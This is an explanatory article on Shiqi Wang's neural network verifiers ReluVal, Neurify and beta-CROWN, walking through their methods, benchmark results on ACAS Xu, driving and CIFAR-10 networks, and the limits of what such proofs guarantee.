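# What Shiqi Wang's neural network verifiers can and cannot guarantee for AI safety

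## Shiqi Wang's work and the kind of proof a verifier gives

Neural network verification seeks mathematical proofs about the behavior of trained neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, using weights set by training. Engineers don't write the rules a network follows, so they can't check them by reading. Instead, they usually run the network on many inputs and count its mistakes. But even a small region of possible inputs contains far more points than anyone can test, and a network that classifies an image correctly may misclassify it after a change too slight for a person to see. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that looks for either a proof that the network meets a stated requirement on every input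 in a region or an input in that region on which the network fails.

Shiqi Wang is a computer scientist who led or co-led the research behind three verifiers: ReluVal, Neurify and beta-CROWN. He received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2022, according to his GitHub profile. His adviser was Suman Jana, whose group treats neural networks, in Jana's words, as "programs to be tested and formally verified". Wang was first author on ReluVal and Neurify, both from 2018, and one of three equal lead contributors to beta-CROWN, from 2021, according to the publication list on his website. He has since worked in industry. He joined Amazon Web Services in May 2022 as an applied scientist and studied the reliability of language models that write code. By April 2026 he had moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs, his listed affiliation in *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on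 teaching language models to program. Other researchers share his name, but the ACL Anthology's page *Shiqi Wang* credits the Meta and Amazon papers to the same person. Wang lists AI safety among his areas of work and appears to have made no public statement about the risks of AI.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a region C of inputs and a function f that someone computes from the network's outputs. The verifier has to show that

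f(x) > 0 for every x in C.

C and f form the specification. Whoever writes it chooses f so that a positive value means acceptable behavior. For example, if an output must stay below 20, f is 20 minus that output.

A run of a verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample or neither. A counterexample is an input in C for which f(x) is zero or negative, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. A proof cannot be checked as quickly, so its value depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answered "undecided" to every question would also be sound. If the verifier reaches its time or step limit before finding a proof or a counterexample, it reports a timeout, and the property may still be true or false. A verifier is complete if, given enough time,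 it always finds one or the other.

The same formula covers the property that researchers have studied most, local robustness. Take a network that recognizes handwritten digits by giving each of the ten digits a score and choosing the highest. Let x₀ be an image of a 7 that the network reads correctly. The region C is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀, that is, every image in which no single pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. For a rival digit, say 1, the function is the margin

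f(x) = score of 7 − score of 1.

If f stays positive throughout C, no permitted change can raise the score for 1 above the score for 7. The verifier attempts the same proof for each of the other eight digits, and if all nine proofs succeed, the network classifies every image in the ball as a 7.

Such a result concerns one image and one radius. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* and tested it on a digit-recognition network with 98.28% accuracy, using 1,000 images drawn at random from the test set. ReluVal proved local robustness for 956 of them at radius 1 and for 721 at radius 2. It did not find counterexamples for all the others, because it timed out on some, and timeouts became more frequent as the radius grew.

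### The ACAS Xu networks

Digits made a side experiment. The main test was a set of 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs that describe an encounter between the system's own aircraft and an intruder:

- ρ, the distance between the two aircraft
- θ, the angle at which the intruder lies relative to the own aircraft's heading
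- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, unlike in the digit network, where the highest score is. The system chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five possibilities) and time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

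What makes these networks attractive as a test case is that people can say what some of the right answers are. If an intruder is straight ahead and closing, "clear of conflict" is wrong. In the appendix of the ReluVal paper this is property 3, and its region is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

A heading difference close to π means that the aircraft fly toward each other. The open-ended inequalities stop where the networks' input range stops, at π for the heading and at 1,200 for both speeds. The required output is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so

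f(x) = score of "clear of conflict" − lowest of the other four scores,

and the verifier has to show that f is positive throughout the region. A proof excludes one bad answer. It leaves open which of the four turns the network advises, and a network that always answered "weak left" would pass. Other properties are stricter: property 5 requires "strong right" whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

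### How ReluVal finds a proof

ReluVal feeds a range of values, or interval, for each input through the network and calculates an interval that must contain the output. Wang and colleagues explain the method on a toy network whose two inputs are the intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and another computes x + y. Each then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output, a steering angle, is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The property to prove is that the angle never exceeds 20.

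Plain interval arithmetic gives 2x + 3y a range of [11, 27] and x + y a range of [5, 11]. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. Subtracting the second range from the first gives an output range of [11 − 11, 27 − 5], or [0, 22]. Because 22 is more than 20, this range doesn't prove that the output stays within the limit, but it isn't evidence of a fault either. The first neuron reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1, so no input does both. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent although they share their inputs, which is called the dependency problem.

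ReluVal's main remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of numbers for as long as it can. With symbolic intervals, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which over the same region ranges from 4 + 2 = 6 to 6 + 10 = 16. This range is exact in this case, and it lies below 20, so the property is proved.

The other remedy is to split the region into pieces and use plain intervals on each. We can split y at 3. For y between 1 and 3, the neurons have ranges [11, 21] and [5, 9], and the output has range [2, 16]. For y between 3 and 5, the neurons have ranges [17, 27] and [7, 11], and the output has range [6, 20]. Together the halves give an output range of [2, 20], which is just tight enough to prove that the output stays within a limit of 20.

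All three answers are sound, including the useless one. For every input in the region, each neuron's value lies inside its calculated interval, and the next step allows for every combination of values from those intervals, including impossible ones. ReLU preserves this because it never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. An interval can therefore be too wide but never too narrow. Symbolic intervals remove only combinations that are algebraically impossible, and splitting the region keeps every input in at least one piece. ReluVal also rounds each bound outward so that the computer's limited precision cannot make an interval too narrow.

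The toy network is an easy case for the symbolic method because neither neuron can go negative. Suppose a hidden neuron computed x − y instead. Its value would run from −1 to 5, and no single linear formula describes what ReLU does over that range. ReluVal then replaces the formula with the constants 0 and 5, which is safe but discards the link to x and y, so the dependency problem returns. This happens at many neurons in real networks, so ReluVal needs both symbolic bounds and bisection. It computes the symbolic bounds first. If they do not settle the property, it runs the network on the midpoint of the region to see whether that is a counterexample. If it isn't, ReluVal bisects the range of one input and starts again on each half. To choose the input, it estimates how steeply the output can change with each one, multiplies that by the width of the input's range, and picks the input with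 the largest product. When an output only rises or only falls with some input, ReluVal does not need to bisect that input, because checking its two end values is enough.

Wang and colleagues prove that if every input range is cut into N equal parts, the excess width of the calculated output range is at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the region and L is a constant that limits how fast the interval calculation can widen. In the toy example, the plain range [0, 22] is 12 wider than the true one, and halving both x and y brings it to [3, 19], an excess of 6. So if f is positive everywhere in the region, enough cuts will prove it. If f is negative somewhere, it is also negative on a small patch around that point, and with enough cuts the midpoint of some piece will fall in that patch. The method is therefore complete in principle, except for properties whose f touches zero without going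 below it. In practice, ReluVal stops after a preset number of rounds and reports a timeout. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs being split. Halving five inputs once makes 32 boxes, while halving each of the 784 pixels of a digit image makes 2 to the power of 784.

### Speed, and what a proof adds to an attack

The standard of comparison in 2018 was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had published in 2017. Reluplex encodes the network and a violation of the property as a system of constraints, then uses a solver to search for a solution. If none exists, the property holds. Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal and Reluplex on ten properties from the Reluplex paper and five new ones. ReluVal settled all fifteen, while Reluplex ran out of time on four. The speedup varied enormously, as a selection of the times shows.

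| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, much slower intruder; score of "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2: same region; that score not the highest | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3: intruder ahead and closing; that score not the lowest | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 6: intruder far away; that score the lowest | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
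| 12: same region as 1; that score the lowest | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |

The paper's main example is property 1, which ReluVal finished in about four hours, while Reluplex ran for more than five days without a result. But the speed-up varies widely even on properties 1, 2 and 12, which share a single input region, from none to more than 20,000 times. The abstract gives the speed-up as 200 times on average, while the body of the paper says "up to" 200 times. Neither description fits the table well, where the median of the fifteen listed speed-ups is 107. The times add up to about 49 hours for ReluVal and at least 17 days for Reluplex, a more modest ratio of 8.5 or more. Property 2 took two thirds of ReluVal's total. Some of the gain may also come from hardware, since ReluVal checks separate pieces of a region on separate processor cores and solvers like Reluplex are hard to run in parallel.

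A faster verifier matters because, when verification takes too long, the alternative is to attack the network and look for failures. Wang and colleagues tested how reliable this is on 40 ACAS Xu properties known to have violations. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, a leading method that starts from a given input and follows the network's gradients toward a failure. With 10 random starting points per property, the attack found violations of 6 of the 40. With 50, it found violations of 24. ReluVal, which needs no starting point, found violations of all 40. The paper does not explain how the 40 were chosen, and if they came from ReluVal's own runs, its perfect score was guaranteed. Either way, an engineer who took a failed attack as a sign of safety would have been wrong about 34 of these properties with 10 starting points and 16 with 50.

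ReluVal can also divide a region into safe and unsafe parts. In one run, the researchers fixed both speeds and both angles, let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet, and checked whether one of the networks always advises "strong right". ReluVal cut the range into 262,144 pieces, proved that 163,915 of them contain no violations, and found at least one violation in each of the others. The network advises "strong right" at every distance up to about 6,402 feet, and violations begin beyond that point.

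## How Neurify and beta-CROWN handle larger networks, and where they stop

Bisecting inputs works for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but not for the 784 pixels of a digit image, where halving the range of one pixel barely narrows the range of the output. In later tests on digit networks, ReluVal timed out every time once the radius reached 5. Neurify and beta-CROWN split the problem by neuron instead, so the number of inputs matters much less. Their limit is the number of unstable neurons in a region, meaning neurons whose input can be either negative or positive within that region.

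### Neurify: splitting neurons instead of inputs

ReluVal replaces the output of an unstable neuron with two constants and so loses its link to the inputs. Later in 2018, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced Neurify, which encloses the output between two parallel sloping lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, the limits are

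u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

For l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is 0.5 and the limits are 0.5z and 0.5(z + 2). The upper limit equals ReLU at both ends of the range and is off by at most 1, at z = 0. The lower limit is exact at z = 0 and off by 1 at both ends. The largest error is therefore 1, compared with 2 for ReluVal's constant limits of 0 and 2. The improvement is greater when the range is not centred on zero. For the neuron x − y in the toy network, which ranges from −1 to 5, the largest error falls from 5 to 5/6. Because z is a formula in the inputs, the sloping limits also keep that formula for the next layer, where terms can still cancel.

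If these limits do not settle whether the property holds, Neurify picks an unstable neuron and considers two cases: z ≤ 0, where the neuron outputs 0, and z > 0, where it outputs z. ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the neuron adds no further error. Neurify starts with the neurons that have the strongest influence on the output.

Each case becomes a list of linear inequalities: the input ranges, the conditions from the splits, and the statement that the property fails. Neurify gives the list to a linear programming solver, a standard program for such systems. If neither case has a solution, the property holds. A solution may not be a real violation, because the loosened problem still lets other neurons take values that the real network never produces. Neurify checks by running the real network on the input the solver found. If the output violates the property, that input is a counterexample.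 If not, Neurify discards it and splits another neuron.

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on Android malware detectors trained on the Drebin collection of apps. The detectors have 545,334 inputs, far too many to bisect. They checked whether adding permissions to a malicious app could make a detector call it harmless, with 500 properties per detector and an hour for each. Neurify settled 479 of the 500 for a detector with 100 ReLU neurons, 459 for one with 210 and 324 for one with 400. All three detectors had the same number of inputs, but timeouts increased with the number of neurons. The paper leaves unclear how many of the settled properties hold, because one table lists as safe what another lists as violated. Neurify was also faster than ReluVal on small networks, taking a little over five hours on the fifteen ACAS Xu properties that took ReluVal about 49.

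### A driving network with 10,276 neurons

The largest network in the Neurify paper is DAVE, which has 10,276 ReLU neurons and is modeled on an Nvidia design for self-driving cars. It takes a color image of 100 by 100 pixels (30,000 input values) and outputs a steering angle. The property to verify is that the angle stays less than 30 degrees from its value on the unaltered image. Wang and colleagues tried ten random images at each radius, again with an hour for each.

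| Radius ε | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

From radius 5 on, verification fails mostly because of the network itself, since at least seven of the ten images have real counterexamples. At radius 2, the main limit is the verifier, which leaves seven images undecided. Thirty degrees is also a generous tolerance for a car, and a stricter one would have been harder to prove.

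Neurify did much better on changes in brightness, which add the same amount to all 30,000 values. The region is then a line rather than a box with 30,000 dimensions, so bisection works again. Neurify proved the property for all ten images when brightness could shift by up to 10, and for three of them when it could shift by up to 70. We can therefore infer little about how hard a proof will be from a network's size unless we also know how freely the inputs can vary within the region.

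### Beta-CROWN: bounds that use the split

Linear programming solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Bound propagation is faster and needs no solver. One version, CROWN, works backward from the output f, replacing each unstable neuron with a linear bound and substituting layer by layer. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds f in the region. Its minimum over an L-infinity ball is easy to find, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller.

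That last step is also why earlier bound propagation ignored the conditions that splits create. For example, a split might restrict the region to inputs with x − y ≥ 0. A calculation that treats x and y separately cannot enforce a condition that involves both. The split still made one neuron exactly linear, but the program then minimized over the whole region, including inputs that belonged to the other case.

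Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restored the missing condition with a multiplier, β. Take x and y between −1 and 1, and suppose that propagation has produced the lower bound x − y + 0.5 for the case x − y ≥ 0. Minimizing over the full square gives −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which proves nothing. Beta-CROWN subtracts β times the quantity that the split requires to be nonnegative:

x − y + 0.5 − β(x − y) = (1 − β)(x − y) + 0.5.

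With β = 1 the inputs cancel, the bound is 0.5 everywhere, and this case is proved.

The step is sound for any β ≥ 0. Every input in this case has x − y ≥ 0, so subtracting β(x − y) never raises the expression there. The new expression's minimum over the full square may therefore be lower than the true minimum for the case, but never higher. A bad choice of β only gives a looser bound. For example, β = 0.5 gives −0.5, and β = 2 gives −1.5 again. For the other half of a split, where the quantity is negative, the program adds the term instead.

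This freedom makes the method well suited to GPUs. The program improves β by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, and it can stop after a few steps because even an unfinished β gives a valid bound. The rest is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many cases at once. Beta-CROWN also tunes α, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the slope of each unstable neuron's lower limit. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with the limits on the inner neurons held fixed, the resulting bound equals the linear solver's. Beta-CROWN can also tighten the inner limits, and then its bound can be tighter than the solver's.

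The multipliers also let the program detect impossible cases. For example, if one split requires x − y ≥ 0.5 and another requires y − x ≥ 0.5, no input satisfies both. If we give the two conditions the same β and subtract both terms, x and y cancel, leaving the old bound plus β. We can make β as large as we like, so the program can discard the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot recognize such cases, so adding splitting does not make it a complete verifier.

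### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, that sort the small color photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They tested 100 properties on each network, with a time limit of one hour. Each property concerned only one wrong class, so proving it did not rule out the other eight. The table gives average seconds per property, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

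| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear solver) | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| Fast-and-Complete (GPU bounds, split conditions ignored) | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| BaDNB (GPU bounds from another method) | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

The competing verifiers' times come from their own authors and partly from other hardware, but the gap between beta-CROWN and the linear solver is too wide for that to explain. Beta-CROWN's advantage comes from examining many more branches. When it chose neurons by the same rule as BaBSR, it examined about 510,000 branches per property on the Base network, against BaBSR's 1,000 or so, in a tenth of the time. The averages also hide that properties tend to be settled quickly or not at all. If a timeout counts as a full hour, three timeouts account for 108 seconds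 of the 118-second average on the Base network, and the other 97 properties took about ten seconds each.

Verified accuracy is a more demanding measure. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the classification. Attacks set an upper limit on it, because no proof can exist for an image if an attack changes its classification. On a convolutional network called ConvBig, beta-CROWN verified 51.6% of images against an upper limit of 55.0%, leaving only 3.4% undecided. On another, CNN-B-Adv, at a radius of 2/255, it verified 46.5% against a limit of 65.0%, so nearly a fifth of the images had neither a proof nor a known counterexample. A competing method based on semidefinite programming, a more compute-intensive form of optimization, verified 32.8% on that network and took more than 25 hours per image,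 compared with 32 seconds for beta-CROWN.

### The exponential worst case

If n neurons are unstable in a region, splitting all of them produces 2ⁿ cases, and at worst the verifier has to check every one before its bounds become exact. Thirty unstable neurons produce more than a billion cases. Beta-CROWN succeeds on networks with far more unstable neurons because most cases need only a few splits before their bound turns positive. When that doesn't happen, a verifier that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

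Better engineering is unlikely to remove this barrier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a contest between verifiers held every year since 2020, describes a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino built from 3-SAT puzzles. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding a choice of true and false values that satisfies every clause in a list. Manino turned each puzzle into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no program can be. Another test set, ReluSplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

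Engineers can instead train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the quantity that training minimizes includes a penalty computed from the verifier's bounds. This favors weights that keep the bounds tight, which leaves fewer neurons unstable. Wang worked on one such method, MixTrain. Certified training lowers accuracy, and lowers it more at larger radii. Konstantin Kaulen used a newer method to train networks for the 2026 competition. One of them, a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 2/255, classified 83.5% of images correctly, with a verified accuracy of 66.0%. The same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with a verified accuracy of 35.5%.

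Certified training doesn't make verification easy either. Kaulen ran a verifier developed from beta-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it timed out on 6.6% of the images for the 2/255 network. A wider version of that network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but timeouts rose to 14.3% and verified accuracy fell to 60.3%. The wider network may be no less robust, because timeouts increased by more than verified accuracy fell.

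### The state of the art in 2026

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2026. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign now develops it, and Wang is not on the 2026 team list. The competition's organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organizers then rescale the points so that each set of problems counts equally. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

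Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679. The organizers recorded no incorrect answers from vibecheck in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation with tunable slopes, with a GPU search that its makers describe as "maybe new". Building a leading verifier evidently no longer takes years of specialist programming. But vibecheck runs into the same kinds of problems as alpha-beta-CROWN, so faster programming has not much expanded what verifiers can handle.

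Alpha-beta-CROWN now handles the old test case, ACAS Xu, easily. It solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds each. It also solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers learned in training), but some of these problems are easier than the network's size suggests. They allow anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values to change, and when only one pixel can change, most neurons stay on one side of zero however large the network is.

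The vision transformers in the competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16. They use the architecture behind language models, cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 1/255, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, or 61.5%. This result can't be compared with the perfect score on VGG-16, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the problems, had removed the images that simple bounds could verify and those that an attack could make the network misclassify.

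Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues note that this set may not expose unsound verifiers, since it contains few if any properties with known violations, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Its result is therefore weak evidence that current verifiers can handle transformers of this size.

Transformers are difficult to verify partly because they multiply values computed from the input and use softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero removes its approximation error because both pieces are straight, but splitting a curve produces two shorter curves, so further splits shrink the error without eliminating it.

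## What a proved property leaves out

A verifier proves only the properties someone has specified. For ReluVal, Wang and colleagues used specifications that cover only a network's inputs and outputs, because even a network's designers rarely know what its inner neurons should compute. People can specify, for example, that a car should steer left when another vehicle approaches from the right. Such specifications are practical to write, but a network can satisfy one in full and still cause an accident.

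### When a small change alters the right answer

Local robustness covers only the balls around the inputs someone chose to check. When a verifier proves it for 90% of a test set, we can expect a similar share among future inputs only if those inputs resemble the test set. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, including Wang, 2021) points out that this condition often fails in security work. Malware changes over time, and an attacker can choose an input unlike any in the test set.

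Local robustness also assumes that no change within the radius alters the right answer, but pixel distance is only a rough guide to what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each of 100 images, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labeled the results. At a radius of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

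A radius of 0.4 is large, since at 0.5 every pixel could move to middle gray, turning every digit into the same blank square. But researchers had trained networks for 0.4 and proved them robust at that radius. One such network, from 2019, came with a proof that at least 87% of test images would keep their correct label under any change within that radius. On the 100 automatic images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but where a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, it guarantees that the network will still answer 3.

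Changing the radius doesn't solve this. A small ball leaves out harmless changes, such as moving the whole digit slightly to one side, because they alter many pixels by a lot, and a larger ball that includes them also includes changes to the image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that pixel distance is hard to replace. If a measure always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, we could label any new image by finding the nearest labeled one, so constructing that measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

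The CIFAR-10 proofs described earlier use much smaller radii, from 1/255 to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on that dataset, so the smaller radii probably include few images whose meaning has changed. But they also exclude most of the variation a camera would capture. On the digits, training with shifted and rotated images brought networks' judgments closer to people's, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

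### Properties closer to what people mean

One reply is to verify networks against changes whose effect on the right answer is known. Neurify's brightness property is an example, and Wang and colleagues also tested contrast, which multiplies every pixel by the same factor. A road looks like the same road after either change, unless the change is extreme. For the driving network, Neurify proved that the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees for all ten images when contrast could fall or rise by 1%. When contrast could fall by half, Neurify proved the property for one image, found counterexamples for two and left seven undecided. The malware property suits this approach even better, because an app that gains permissions but keeps its code is as malicious as before, so the right answer is the same throughout the region. Each proof still applies to only one image or app.

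Chen and colleagues went further and proved global properties, which hold for every input. Their classifiers give each input x a score F(x), which is higher for more suspicious inputs. The simplest property is monotonicity in a feature j: if x and x′ differ only in that feature, and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then F(x) ≤ F(x′). One of their classifiers detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites tend to run many background threads, so adding threads must never lower the score. Another property concerns features that attackers can change with almost no effort, such as the name of a hash function. If the classifier rates a site malicious with at least 98% confidence, changing only those features must not make it rate the site benign.

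These classifiers are sets of if-then rules, not neural networks. The rules compare features with thresholds, and the score is the sum of the values attached to the rules that apply. The thresholds divide all possible inputs into a finite number of groups, so a solver can search for any pair of inputs that breaks a property. If it finds, for example, a site that scores lower with three threads than with one, the training program adds a constraint that the values of the rules that apply with three threads must total at least as much as those that apply with one. The program then retrains the classifier and calls the solver again. It stops when the solver finds no pair that breaks the property or when no classifier can meet all the constraints.

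Guaranteeing the properties reduced accuracy modestly. A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter satisfied five global properties at once, with a true positive rate 5.4% lower and a false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of a standard model without guarantees. But a classifier that gave every input the same score would also satisfy all five properties, so satisfying them is little evidence of accuracy, which still has to be measured on data. The properties also depend on features that people understand. A security expert can say whether each of the mining detector's seven features should raise or lower the score, but nobody can do that for a single pixel in a photograph. Neural networks are also harder to train this way. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, ART, that would guarantee global properties if a certain training error reached zero, which it never did in the experiments.

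### From one decision to a whole flight

The usual properties of the ACAS Xu networks cover only one advisory at a time. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and closing. It doesn't guarantee that the turn the network advises and the fifty advisories after it will keep the aircraft apart. Whether they stay apart depends on the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so changes the network's next input.

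Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the loop never leads to a near collision, which they define as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. They worked backward from near collisions, dividing all such states into 1,267,200 pieces according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing relative altitude. For each piece, they calculated every state from which the aircraft could have arrived one second earlier, given the previous advisory.

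The program then had to find out in which of those earlier states the networks would have issued that advisory. To make this easy, Bak and Tran changed the system slightly, rounding the state to a grid before passing it to a network. The grid's steps were at first 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This left a finite number of inputs, so the program could run the network on each one instead of calculating bounds. It kept the states that produced the right advisory and stepped back another second. If every path ran out of possible earlier states, the rounded system was safe. If a path reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the program had found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran then replayed that encounter without rounding, and if no collision occurred, they repeated the search on a finer grid.

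The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, both aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The system's own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and has already moved clear of the intruder's path, so the two would miss each other if the system did nothing. The network advises a weak right turn when they are about 54,500 feet apart. It keeps advising right turns, which bring the aircraft back across the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later the two are 254 feet apart.

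Bak and Tran assumed almost ideal conditions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions would weaken a safety proof, since real intruders turn and real pilots hesitate, but they make a counterexample more convincing because bad sensors or a slow pilot can't have caused the failure. The result concerns the early prototype and does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. But the prototype's networks are the ones for which verifiers have proved so many properties, and those proofs remain correct.

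The method also proved that no path leads to a near collision when the own aircraft's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Checking the 3.7 million cases took about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so the guarantee holds only if engineers install the rounding too. The method also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At the highest speeds, aircraft flying toward each other get 2,400 feet closer in that time, enough to pass through the 500-foot zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

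Random simulation would have missed much of this. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the relative altitude was changing. Across all 150 million simulations with changing relative altitude, no near collision involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

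### Proofs about a controller and its surroundings

Verifiers can now handle some closed loops directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine a controller with a model of the system it steers. In state x, the controller chooses the action π(x), and the model f predicts the next state, g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

To prove that the system settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. We can think of it as height above the bottom of a bowl. The verifier has to show that

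V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0

for every other state x in a region, so that each step leads downhill. For example, if each step halves x and V(x) = x², the difference is x² − x²/4 = ¾x², which is positive everywhere except at the target, zero. This has the same form as the verification problem for a single network, but the conclusion covers all future steps, provided that no step leads out of the region. At the target itself the difference is zero, so the tutorial's code allows a small tolerance. A proof of safety works in a similar way, with a barrier function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The verifier shows that no single step crosses the barrier, and it follows that no sequence of steps does either.

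Alpha-beta-CROWN can treat π, f and V as one large calculation, even when all three are neural networks. Someone still has to find a suitable V, and Li and colleagues describe ways to train it together with the controller. Their introductory Lyapunov example has only two state variables. The proof also depends on f, so if f describes an intruder that never turns, even a correct proof doesn't establish that the system is safe from intruders that turn.

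### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs described so far mostly treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every operation. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A computer that keeps only seven decimal places rounds both ends to zero. Multiplying by a weight of 1,000 should give a range from 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the computer still gets zero. ReluVal avoids this with outward rounding, which moves the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up.

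In tests by Wang and colleagues, some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false because of rounding. They noted in the Neurify paper that on property 2, Reluplex reported false counterexamples for two safe networks and stopped early. As a result, the running-time comparison showed no speed-up for ReluVal on that property and understates ReluVal's advantage.

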